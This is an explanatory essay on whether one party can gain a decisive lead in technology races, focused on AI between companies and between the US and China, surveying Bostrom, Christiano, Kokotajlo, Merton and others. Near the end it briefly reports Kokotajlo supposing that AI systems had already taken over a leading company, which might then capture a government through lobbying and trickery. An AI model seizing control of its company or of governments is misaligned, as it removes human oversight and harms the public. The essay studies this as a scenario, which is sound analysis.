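# Decisive leads in technology races: how likely they are and what a leader owes

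## What a lead in a technology race is

In a technology race, two or more companies, governments or alliances work towards the same technical capability, and each expects to gain from having it first. The nuclear weapons programmes of the 1940s and 1950s are the most complete historical example. The current example is artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies compete with one another and the United States competes with China.

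Any such race raises the questions of whether one party can get far enough ahead to dominate the rest and, if so, what it should do with that position, especially towards rivals who are catching up. The second question depends on the first, because a duty to restrain rivals would never apply if nobody were ever far enough ahead to restrain them. The size of the lead also limits how far a leader can slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that if US companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes him and reports that none of the people Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

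### Race, lead and lag

Some races have several winners. For example, more than one car maker can do well out of the same engine. People worry about AI partly because its race might have at most one winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counts this among the dangers of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that an arms race can leave both sides worse off in absolute terms, even while one gains power over the other.

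One side can also race against a rival that is not racing. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks). In early 2025 Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party on whether it wanted the kind of AI that would bring dominance.

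A *lead* is the time by which one party reaches a given capability before another. The second party's *lag* is the same interval. Neither means much unless we specify who is ahead of whom, and at what. A typical figure for AI, from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, is that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. That figure is an average over many abilities, and the lag on any one of them can differ. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories are closest to the American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps on its own.

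A lead in capability is also easy to confuse with an advantage in inputs. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people cite this as a sign that it is winning. Qian replies that the scarce input is advanced chips, and that spare power does not make up for a lack of them. People make a similar mistake about adoption when they take wide use of a country's models as evidence that those models are the best.

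Even with the parties and the capability fixed, the length of a lead in months depends on how it is measured, because developers release models at intervals. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in July, and the follower releases a model that scores 105 in October. The lag is nine months if measured from the January model, which the follower has just passed, and three if measured from the July model, which it has not yet reached. It is six if measured from April, when a straight line through the leader's two scores crosses 105. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes these three options and prefers the fitted line. That seems right, but differences of a month or two between published estimates may come only from the choice of method.

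### First, far ahead, and dominant

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has one when it has "a level of technological and other advantages" that is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A project could have this advantage without using it. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace (2014) therefore asks separately whether some project will get the advantage and, if so, whether it will use it to become the world's single top decision-maker.

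The bar for a decisive strategic advantage is very high, and it changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology which would have allowed someone to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since a dominant party may have to be safe from attack, including attacks that nobody can yet mount. Two nuclear powers, for example, can each destroy the other without being able to govern it. For smaller advantages, Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, proposes the term *major strategic advantage*, which requires only enough power "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society", even if the party has no prospect of ruling anyone.

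Much of the argument about technology races fails to distinguish between being first, being far ahead, and being able to turn a lead into power over others. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in October 1957, but the United States followed within four months. The United States was both first and far ahead with the atomic bomb, which it had for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but it did not gain control over the rest of the world.

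*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that joins all three conditions in one chain. According to the doctrine, the first party to build sufficiently advanced AI uses it for AI research, so its lead keeps growing and nobody can catch up. It then uses the AI to develop weapons and defences, until it can disable its opponents cheaply and at little risk. Finally, it can stop every other AI programme by threat or by force. Each step needs its own argument, and critics have disputed different steps.

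*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes that being first leads to being far ahead. It identifies a "durable lead assumption" in American policy, the belief that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent position, and argues that AI advantages erode much faster than this belief implies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) focuses more on whether being far ahead leads to dominance. Because the leader's opponents would have nuclear weapons, the leader might need a lead sudden and large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence before it could dictate to anyone.

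History gives some support to doubts about that later step. The United States was by any measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and Mateusz counts all three wars as failures to impose the political outcome it wanted. His more extreme case is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal. Its few inhabitants have stone-age tools and have met attempts at contact with violence, and outsiders have not imposed their will on them by any means they would find morally acceptable. The example is weaker than it looks, as Mateusz partly concedes, because outsiders have little to gain from the island and so have not tried very hard. But it does show that the outcome depends not only on the gap in technology but also on what the stronger side wants and what it would have to do or give up to get it.

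A party may also be far ahead but gain no power because it sells what it has. Grace imagines an AI whose copies are together worth more than the rest of humanity's efforts. If the copies work for thousands of different customers, nobody can use them as a single force. She thinks new technologies usually turn out this way, and her example is the inventor of writing, who would have done badly by keeping it secret to seize power alone.

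Rivals can also have similar technology while the gap between their economies grows. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) defines the term as an economic regime in which the differences between leader and follower widen over time, so that the follower is less and less able to compete. In RAND's simulations, some early leads fade, but under other assumptions even a modest lead compounds into extreme dominance. A companion article, Geopolitics of AGI's *Decisive Economic Advantage*, warns that catching up in technology doesn't prove a follower has caught up economically, since it may match the leader's models and still fall behind in what it earns from them.

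### From months to a ratio

How much a lag of some months matters depends on how fast the field is moving. If a capability doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months the leader has $2^{t/d}$ times what it started with. A follower with a lag of $L$ months is where the leader was $L$ months ago, at $2^{(t-L)/d}$. Dividing one by the other leaves

$$\text{ratio} = 2^{L/d}.$$

For AI, a common measure of capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need for it. Amadori and colleagues cite the research organisation METR's finding that this length doubles about every seven months. They also give two points on the curve, 30-second tasks in March 2023 and 15-minute tasks in February 2025. That is a thirtyfold rise in 23 months, or a doubling about every 4.7 months. The difference between the two doubling times is a warning that $d$ is not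 constant. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds a similar change of pace on its own index of model capability, where the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before.

With a lead of $L = 6.5$ months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.9 if the doubling time is seven months, and about 3.1 if it is four months.

| Lag | Ratio if capability doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 4 months |
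|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 14 months | 4.0 | 11.3 |
| 24 months | 10.8 | 64 |

When progress speeds up, a follower that keeps the same lag falls further behind in capability. If the doubling time drops from seven months to four, the follower would have to cut its lag from 6.5 months to about 3.7 to hold the ratio at 1.9. Even at a steady ratio, the difference grows as both improve. At 1.9 to 1, when the leader's model manages one-hour tasks, the rival's manages tasks of about 32 minutes, a difference of under half an hour. Once the leader's model reaches 16 hours, the rival's is at about eight and a half, a difference of more than seven hours.

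Some measures of capability have no natural doubling. Epoch AI's index, for example, measures gaps in points. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. This is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5. Putting $L = 4$ into the formula would not give this 8-point gap.

All these figures measure performance on tests and tasks, not military power. A country whose models can finish software jobs three times as long does not necessarily have three times the missiles, or a way to overcome its rival's. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a passage to Grace's guide, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Productivity and task length are different quantities,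 so the comparison is rough, but if task length doubles every four months, a ratio of 10,000 corresponds to a lag of almost four and a half years. A small lead can still matter when an ability has a threshold, since a model that can just break into a well-defended network may be only slightly better, by any ratio, than one that just fails to.

### Whose lead over whom

One country can lead another by seven months without any company being seven months ahead of its nearest competitor. Suppose one American company reaches a capability in January, a second American company in February, and the best Chinese laboratory in August. The United States leads China by seven months, but the leading company has only one month to act before its nearest rival catches up.

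Epoch AI's widely quoted average lag of seven months is between countries, comparing the best American model with the best Chinese one at each date. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American labs at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. If any one of the Chinese labs falls behind, the lag between the countries need not change, because another can produce the best Chinese model.

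Who has the most resources also depends on whether one compares projects or countries. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, says the relevant measure is the computing power gathered in a single project. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. A government that merged its country's efforts could therefore change the order of the race without buying more chips. The AI Futures Project thinks China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its computing power better than the United States did.

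The largest unit in common use is the coalition. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing gaps in export controls and stopping rivals from training on the outputs of American models. For a 24-month lead, the ratios in the table are about 11 and 64, though a coalition's lead helps its members only to the extent that they act together. The people who build a system also may not be the ones who decide what to do with it. Grace makes this point about projects in general, and adds that a large state that saw superintelligence coming might take control of the company building it. The company's lead would then become the state's.

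### Visible and private leads

Outsiders usually date a capability by the release of the first model that shows it, so they measure the lead between releases. The lead inside the laboratories may be longer or shorter. In principle, outsiders can correct for this by adding the time the leader kept its model private and subtracting the time the follower kept its own private.

For AI, the correction probably increases the American lead. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. The article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though that figure is a personal estimate. If it is right, the extra two months multiply the ratio between leader and follower by about 1.2 with a seven-month doubling time and by about 1.4 with a four-month one. A leader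 that uses its unreleased models for research may also be gaining speed that no outsider can see. Rivals must decide how to respond to a lead whose true length only the leader knows.

### Four views

Some think rivals in a technology race stay too close for any of them to gain a decisive lead. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarizes the argument for this view before disputing it: progress comes from many projects at once, it spreads through trade and theft, and coalitions form against whoever is in front. Others think one developer can pull away, especially if AI takes over the work of improving AI. Some writers want a leader to restrain its rivals by denying them chips and other inputs, by making enforced agreements, or, as a last resort, by using sabotage or force. Others want it to slow down or share what it has.

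## The case that rivals stay close behind

People who expect rivals to stay close together argue that an invention becomes possible once the earlier discoveries, tools and materials it depends on exist. In their view, several capable parties are by then working on the same problem, so they finish at about the same time. Anyone who doesn't find the answer independently copies it from someone who has, so nobody gets far ahead for long. The early claims in this argument come from the history of science, where the debate over them is more than a century old.

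### Discoveries whose time had come

In *The Superorganic*, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber (1917) argued that what a civilization discovers depends on what it already knows, and hardly at all on which gifted people are born into it. One of his main examples is the theory of natural selection. Charles Darwin had kept the idea to himself for twenty years when Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at it too, which pushed Darwin to publish. Kroeber argued that if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin had then fallen fatally ill before publishing, others who were close behind would soon have done the work. He also thought that if Darwin had been born fifty years earlier, he would have missed the idea, rejected it, or found that nobody could use it.

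Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1865, and biologists ignored it. In 1900 three researchers independently rediscovered it within weeks of one another, and Kroeber concludes that nobody could have discovered it at any other time. Mendel had discovered it 35 years earlier, but Kroeber dates a discovery from when science takes it up. That makes sense in a history of biology but less in a technology race, because a company or government that finds something early can use it without anyone else's recognition.

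In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. According to the profile *William Fielding Ogburn*, he explained this by arguing that inventions are mostly new combinations of existing things. He took people's mental ability to be nearly constant, so only the stock of things to combine changes over time. Everyone with access to the same stock can find the same combinations.

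Robert Merton, also a sociologist, took the idea furthest, proposing in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science* that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. A discovery may have only one discoverer because others stopped looking once it was published. Keeping a discovery secret doesn't prevent others from making it. Much of the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish's work was still unknown after his death, and others later made the same discoveries.

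Merton's claim is hard to refute, since any discovery made by one researcher might also have been made by others if they had kept going. Kevin Kelly writes in *Progression of the Inevitable* that convincing proof would require running history more than once. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) offers some statistical support for the core claim, using data from journal articles, but disputes Merton's statistical model.

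A later paper, Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), specifies more carefully when discoveries become inevitable: the necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and an appreciable number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. Nobody knows how large that number has to be, because the records usually leave out those who tried and failed. If a funder supported only one or two groups to avoid duplication, the discovery might not come for a long time. Merton also thinks a scientist of genius does what would otherwise take a considerable number of less talented ones. If so, a rival without a genius can still keep up by employing more people.

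In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?* (1917), the anthropologist Edward Sapir objected that Kroeber had shrewdly taken his examples from inventions and scientific theories, where inevitability is easiest to defend. The objection barely weakens the claim that rivals in a technology race will invent the same things, but it matters for what they do afterwards. Sapir asks whether the law in New Orleans would be the same if Napoleon had never lived. Similarly, even if several governments were bound to get a weapon, what the first one did with it could depend on who was in charge.

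### Against the sole inventor

In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the law professor Mark Lemley (2011) argues that two or more teams, working independently, made almost every important invention at nearly the same time. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day. Eight people developed steamboats, and Americans remember Robert Fulton mainly because he obtained a broad patent, decades after others had made their claims. Lemley adds that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. He uses this history to criticise patent law, which assumes that a patent rewards someone for an invention the public would otherwise have gone without.

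Lemley gives several reasons why inventors finish at about the same time. They respond to the same demand from customers. When an input gets cheaper or better, everyone can use it at once. Improved batteries, for example, would let many firms make portable versions of devices that once needed a wall socket. Most inventions are also small steps, and no one can take the next step until someone has taken the one before it. Finally, inventors draw on shared knowledge of how the world works, a point Lemley takes from the economic historian Joel Mokyr. But when people guard knowledge closely, few can invent anything, and simultaneous inventions become rare.

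Attempts to block rivals can also lead them to better technology. James Watt's steam engine patents were so broad that later engineers looked for ways around them, and one of the resulting designs made steam engines practical.

However, finishing close together doesn't always leave rivals equal. According to Kroeber, the long fight over the telephone monopoly was decided by the few hours between Bell's filing and Gray's, and the law gave Bell an exclusive right. The Wright brothers' aircraft was soon inferior to those of Glenn Curtiss and others, but Lemley says the brothers delayed these planes by over a decade with patent lawsuits. No court could enforce such a monopoly between the United States and China, but a country with some other way to stop its rivals could still gain as much from a short lead.

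### Gradual progress in a large world

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has two arguments for expecting AI developers to stay close to one another. The first is that progress will be gradual. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build it earlier. The first superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that already had AI systems nearly as good, and those systems would already have transformed economies and armies. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that Christiano expects the world economy, which now doubles about every 25 years, to double within four years before it ever doubles within one.

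His other argument, in the passage he wrote for Grace's guide, is about size. A small group with better technology will still do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs the difference in size. If a project has a share $s$ of the world's resources, then to match everyone else's output it must be more productive than they are by a factor of

$$m = \frac{1-s}{s}.$$

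To match the combined output of the rest of the world, a project with 1% of the world's resources would have to use them 99 times as productively, and one with 0.01% about 10,000 times as productively.

Christiano's estimate of a 10,000-fold rise was for a team with a billion dollars, which would give it the output of a $10 trillion economy. That was about an eighth of the world economy at the time, which was close to $80 trillion a year. One reader of Grace's guide objected that the team wouldn't need to outproduce the whole world, since it might only have to match the armies of the strongest countries, or could steal what others produced. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought others were more likely to seize a very rich company's assets than to let it steal theirs.

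He does allow that if AI research suddenly became far more important than other activities, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could have 90% of the resources that mattered. He thinks this is not too likely, and even less likely if people see the change coming.

The economist Robin Hanson supports the idea that no single insight puts a project far ahead. Grace quotes him recalling that, in nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had already found. But those nine years ended in the 1990s, long before the design behind today's language models existed.

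Christiano's argument from size gets weaker as projects grow. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a report that OpenAI estimated that a single five-gigawatt data centre would cost $100 billion. A project with that budget would need only a hundredfold rise in productivity to reach the same $10 trillion. The argument from gradual progress is also open to dispute. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has argued that one project could gain a decisive lead even if progress is gradual.

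### How followers copy

Gilad Abiri, whose *Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes that AI leads last, describes several ways in which knowledge gets out.

The most open way knowledge reaches rivals is publication. Scientists publish because science rewards whoever is first, though Merton observes that the same reward makes them secretive while the work is in progress. AI developers also publish whole models. According to Abiri, they released 65.7% of 2023's foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) as open source, up from 44.4% the year before. Those percentages count all models, so we can't tell from them whether the best ones were open. A model can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did in March 2023. Other people soon built many new models from it.

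Employees take what they know to their next job. Confidentiality agreements and trade secret law can stop them from disclosing specific facts, but not from using their general skill, such as a sense of which approaches tend to fail. Abiri cites a finding that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs in the previous year.

Spies can steal what a developer tries to keep secret. A breach at OpenAI in 2023 exposed internal details of its AI development. Theft might help a follower more in AI than it did with nuclear weapons, because a state with a stolen bomb design still had to build reactors and produce fissile material. One reader of Grace's guide suggested that a state leaving a joint AI project might need only to steal some thumb drives. Even so, a thief could take months to switch to a rival's approach, because it might believe for a while that its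 own approach would win, and the stolen code might not suit its computers.

In reverse engineering, a follower works backwards from the finished product. In the 1940s Soviet engineers took apart American B-29 bombers that had landed in the Soviet Far East and built a close copy called the Tu-4. Customers of a closed AI model can't take it apart, because it runs on the developer's computers, but they can train another model on its answers, a practice called distillation.

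Finally, a leader's success shows followers that the technology works. Before anyone has succeeded, a government that puts the chance of success at one in ten should pay for an attempt only if success would be worth more than ten times the cost. If a rival's success makes it nearly certain that the project will work, success has to be worth only a little more than the cost. A leader can withhold this information by hiding the technology. It can then still use the technology for its own research, but can't sell it openly or threaten anyone with it.

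Followers also benefit from falling costs, which Abiri considers perhaps the most important reason that AI leads don't last. Matching the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70% a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's resources can afford what the leader built about two years later. The United States has roughly ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China, so if falling costs were China's only help, it would lag by about two years, but the usual estimates are closer to seven months. This very rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers are also gaining from copying, from better methods of their own, or from using a larger share of their computing power to train their best models.

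DeepSeek seems to have found some better methods. In January 2025 it matched OpenAI's o1 model with a reported $6 million in training costs, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, though its full development cost was probably much higher. It also used chips subject to US export restrictions, which may have encouraged it to find another method, as Watt's patents encouraged his rivals to do.

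An AI lead could matter even if it lasts only months. Abiri accepts that giving up safety rules for speed might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His argument shows that a leader should expect rivals to catch up, but it doesn't rule out the leader doing something important before then.

### Inventing a technology and using it

A country can also gain on the leader without matching its inventions. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that when many industries can use a technology, as with electricity and computers, spreading it through the economy has mattered more to national power than inventing it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the strongest economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through American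 industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary engineers. A century later Japan led in parts of the electronics industry, but it didn't overtake the United States, which used computers more widely.

If Ding is right, being first to invent something may bring less power than people expect. But his argument doesn't imply that countries stay close together, since one that is much better at spreading technology can still pull far ahead, as the United States did. His argument also concerns changes that take decades, whereas a weapon that one project could build and use alone would not have to spread through an economy first.

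### Who can afford to build it

The argument is weakest where it moves from many people having an idea to several parties building it. Kelly cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison. Someone with a modest workshop could make a light bulb, and the Wright brothers developed their aeroplane while running a bicycle shop. Very few organisations can pay for a $100 billion data centre, however many researchers understand what to do with one. Merton's condition that an appreciable number of people work on the problem may therefore not hold, even if the knowledge is available to everyone.

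Two well-funded organisations could still be enough to prevent a monopoly, but whether they stay close would depend on their own decisions and luck. One might run out of money, merge with the leader or lose access to chips, and there might be nobody to replace it.

Abiri recognises that people who expect lasting leads point to this cost barrier, to export controls on chips, and to the trouble customers would have in replacing a model built into their software. He replies partly that costs fall quickly. That is true of matching an older model, but the cost of building the newest ones has risen, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to roughly $100 million for American models in the class of o1, so fewer followers can afford to develop new capabilities.

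## The case that one developer can pull far ahead

### Takeoff and the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argues that the outcome of a race to advanced AI depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the usual gap between projects. He uses "takeoff" to mean AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish it before any other project begins. If it lasts years or decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. A takeoff of some months could go either way.

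Suppose the second project is six months behind. In a two-week takeoff, the leader would finish more than five months before its rival started. In a ten-year takeoff, six months would be only a twentieth of the total time. Christiano expects gradual progress, and many people conclude from this that no project will gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that progress would be gradual but argued that this doesn't rule out such an advantage.

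### Thirty years in the industrial era

Kokotajlo's post, which AI Impacts republished, starts from Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought that even in such a future there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate the world. He did not assume that the project would do so, since it might, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

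To compare armies from different years, he borrows the Elo ratings that chess players use. A player who is rated $D$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

which is about 91% for a difference of 400 points. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world had been in 1910. More generally, he claims that several times in the past 300 years one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years before.

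Most of his evidence is about ships and aircraft. By 1860, one iron-hulled steamship could defeat a whole fleet of the best ships of 1850, and later designs did the same to the steamships. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, the newer planes would keep winning until they ran out of ammunition. He also thinks any great power of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had let it.

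Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, leaves supplies out of his comparison. An army of 1939 sent back to 1910 would need more fuel, spare parts and high-grade steel than the industry of 1910 produced. It might win every battle until its tanks ran out of petrol. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it were far ahead in software but depended on other people's factories for chips and weapons.

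If we accept the 30-year figure anyway, a lead of $30/k$ years should be enough when change runs $k$ times faster than in the industrial era. That is three years if $k$ is 10, and under four months if $k$ is 100. No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution, so Kokotajlo still had to explain how an AI project could gain an equivalent lead.

### Hoarding

People often told him that a project could pull ahead of the world only by innovating faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a simple model in which each project innovates at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hide each innovation. A project can use everything that anyone has published, plus its own hidden innovations.

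Suppose three projects make 10, 8 and 6 innovations a year. If each hides half, they publish 5, 4 and 3, which gives everyone 12 to use. The leader also has its 5 hidden ones, for a total of 17, and the second project has its 4, for a total of 16. If only the leader hides its work, and hides all of it, it has 24 (its own 10 plus the 14 that the others publish), while the others have 14.

| What the projects hide | Fastest project (makes 10) | Second (makes 8) | Slowest (makes 6) |
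|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| All three hide half | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| Only the fastest hides, and hides everything | 24 | 14 | 14 |
| Only the slowest hides, and hides everything | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| All three hide everything | 10 | 8 | 6 |

One-sided secrecy matters more here than speed. Even the slowest project gets 6 innovations a year ahead of the others if it hides everything while they publish. In general, if project $i$ makes $r_i$ innovations a year and hides a share $h_i$ of them, its gap over project $j$ grows each year by

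$$h_i r_i - h_j r_j.$$

Published innovations drop out of the formula because both projects have them, so a leader that makes 10 of the world's 24 innovations can pull away from every other project without outproducing the rest of the world combined.

The gap grows even faster if having more innovations helps a project make new ones, which Kokotajlo left out of the simple version. However, the leader's large advantage lasts only while its rivals keep publishing. Once they notice and hide everything too, the fastest project gains only 2 innovations a year on the second-fastest. The example also ignores independent rediscovery, which would shrink the gap by one each time a rival found something the leader had hidden.

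### Leaks, sales and coalitions

Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common, even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, because people would behave much as they do now, work in the same kinds of companies and governments, and use much the same internet. A secret that lasts a year today would still last about a year, but a year's lead would cover much more technological progress.

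That reply is about how often secrets escape, but how much escapes each time also matters. A spy who copies a finished AI model gets the combined result of hundreds of hidden innovations, even without understanding any of them. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model. On a five-level scale of security for AI developers, they place the companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would withstand the strongest states' most determined efforts. They doubt that any company could reach level 4 or 5 within a few months. However, a stolen model goes out of date, and the thief needs enough skill and computing power to run and improve it.

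Secrecy also costs money. A project that doesn't sell its best work may fall behind rivals that sell theirs and spend the income on research. Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already went years without a profit. DeepMind, for example, was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He thought investors, a parent company or a government could support a silent leader for five years or so. This was easier to believe in 2019 than now, when a single data centre may cost $100 billion. The leader could instead sell its model's answers and keep its methods secret, but rivals could then use those answers for distillation.

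A coalition could do more damage by shutting the leader out. If the two slower projects in the example shared their innovations only with each other, each would have 14 a year and the leader only its own 10. Kokotajlo thought such a coalition would be hard to form, because AI progress comes more from rare, talented people talking face to face than from trade among millions. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. But a broad coalition would spread control over many more people, as he partly concedes, so this is not the outcome people worry about. His point about talent has also weakened as computing power has become more important, although high costs mean a coalition would need fewer members.

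As he recalls it, England tried to hoard its early industrial technology by law but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He answers that an entire economy leaks much more than one company does. He imagined the leading AI companies becoming secretive early in the period of fast change. The leader would start a year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales might cut this to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but at 10 to 100 times the speed they would equal only 5 to 50 years. Six months would meet his own standard of 30 years only if change ran at least 60 times faster.

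### Ideas and months

A few months after writing the post, Kokotajlo realised that it contained a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, he explains that he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time. If the leader has 30 hidden ideas and its rival gains 10 ideas a year, the rival needs three years to get to where the leader is now. If the rival starts to gain 100 a year, it needs less than four months. A gap of $G$ ideas is therefore worth

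$$L = \frac{G}{v}$$

years, where $v$ is the number of ideas the rival gains each year. When everyone's research runs ten times faster, the leader has to hide ten times as many ideas just to keep the same lead in time.

Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their work secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart when they reach full speed. In practice, a leader would get many of its new ideas from public research. If it found 10% of them itself and took 90% from others, public research would be like a strong tailwind supplying nine-tenths of both cars' acceleration. The distance between the cars would grow slightly, but the time between them would shrink greatly.

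In the three-project example, if the fastest project hides everything for three years while the others publish, it ends up 30 innovations ahead. That is a lead of about 26 months at its rivals' pace of 14 a year. If all three projects then become ten times as productive, the rivals gain 140 a year, and the same 30 innovations are a lead of under three months. A year later the gap has more than quadrupled to 130 innovations, but the lead has recovered only to about 11 months.

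This undoes much of the 2019 argument. A company that enters the period of fast change three years ahead has only three years' worth of ideas at the old pace. To have the equivalent of 30 industrial years, it must find and hide nine times as many more. In the *Review*, Kokotajlo says that holding a three-year lead under these conditions is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. When a reader suggested that his main conclusion survived, he answered that the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely AI progress is spread, the less likely anyone is to gain a decisive advantage.

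He didn't give up the idea altogether. He still thought that faster progress shortens the lead a party needs, and that technology companies fairly often lead by 0.3 to 3 years. A leader can also lengthen its lead by attracting talent and investment, collecting data from more users, or lobbying for rules that keep competitors out. He thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive lead.

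Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight a government if it could take control of one through lobbying, activism and perhaps trickery. He usually imagined that AI systems would already have taken over the company.

Much therefore depends on whether the leader's own share of progress is nearer 10% or 30%. AI that does AI research could raise that share, because only the leader can use the models it hasn't released.

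### AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Bostrom, more cautiously, models the speed of improvement as the skilled effort applied divided by the difficulty of improving the system further. AIs doing research would add to the effort, but the difficulty might rise too.

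In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) turn this into a measurable condition. They start with algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power a developer needs to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match the old model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

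Suppose a developer raises its algorithmic efficiency by 1%. Its new methods may make further discoveries easier or harder to find, and we can write the direct effect on the rate of discovery as $s$ percent. The same 1% also makes its AI more capable by $c$ percent, and each 1% of extra capability raises the rate of discovery by $r$ percent. Progress speeds up without any extra people or computers if

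$$s + rc > 1.$$

If the sum is below 1, progress gradually slows unless the developer adds more people or computers. With made-up values of $s = 0.4$, $c = 0.5$ and $r = 1$, the sum is 0.9 and the acceleration fades. If AI became more useful to researchers and $r$ rose to 1.4, the sum would be 1.1 and progress would feed itself. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that $s$ alone is well below 1, so whether the sum exceeds 1 depends largely on what AI adds.

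Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the figure at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents came out. They conclude that the feedback is now too weak to sustain acceleration but is getting stronger, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

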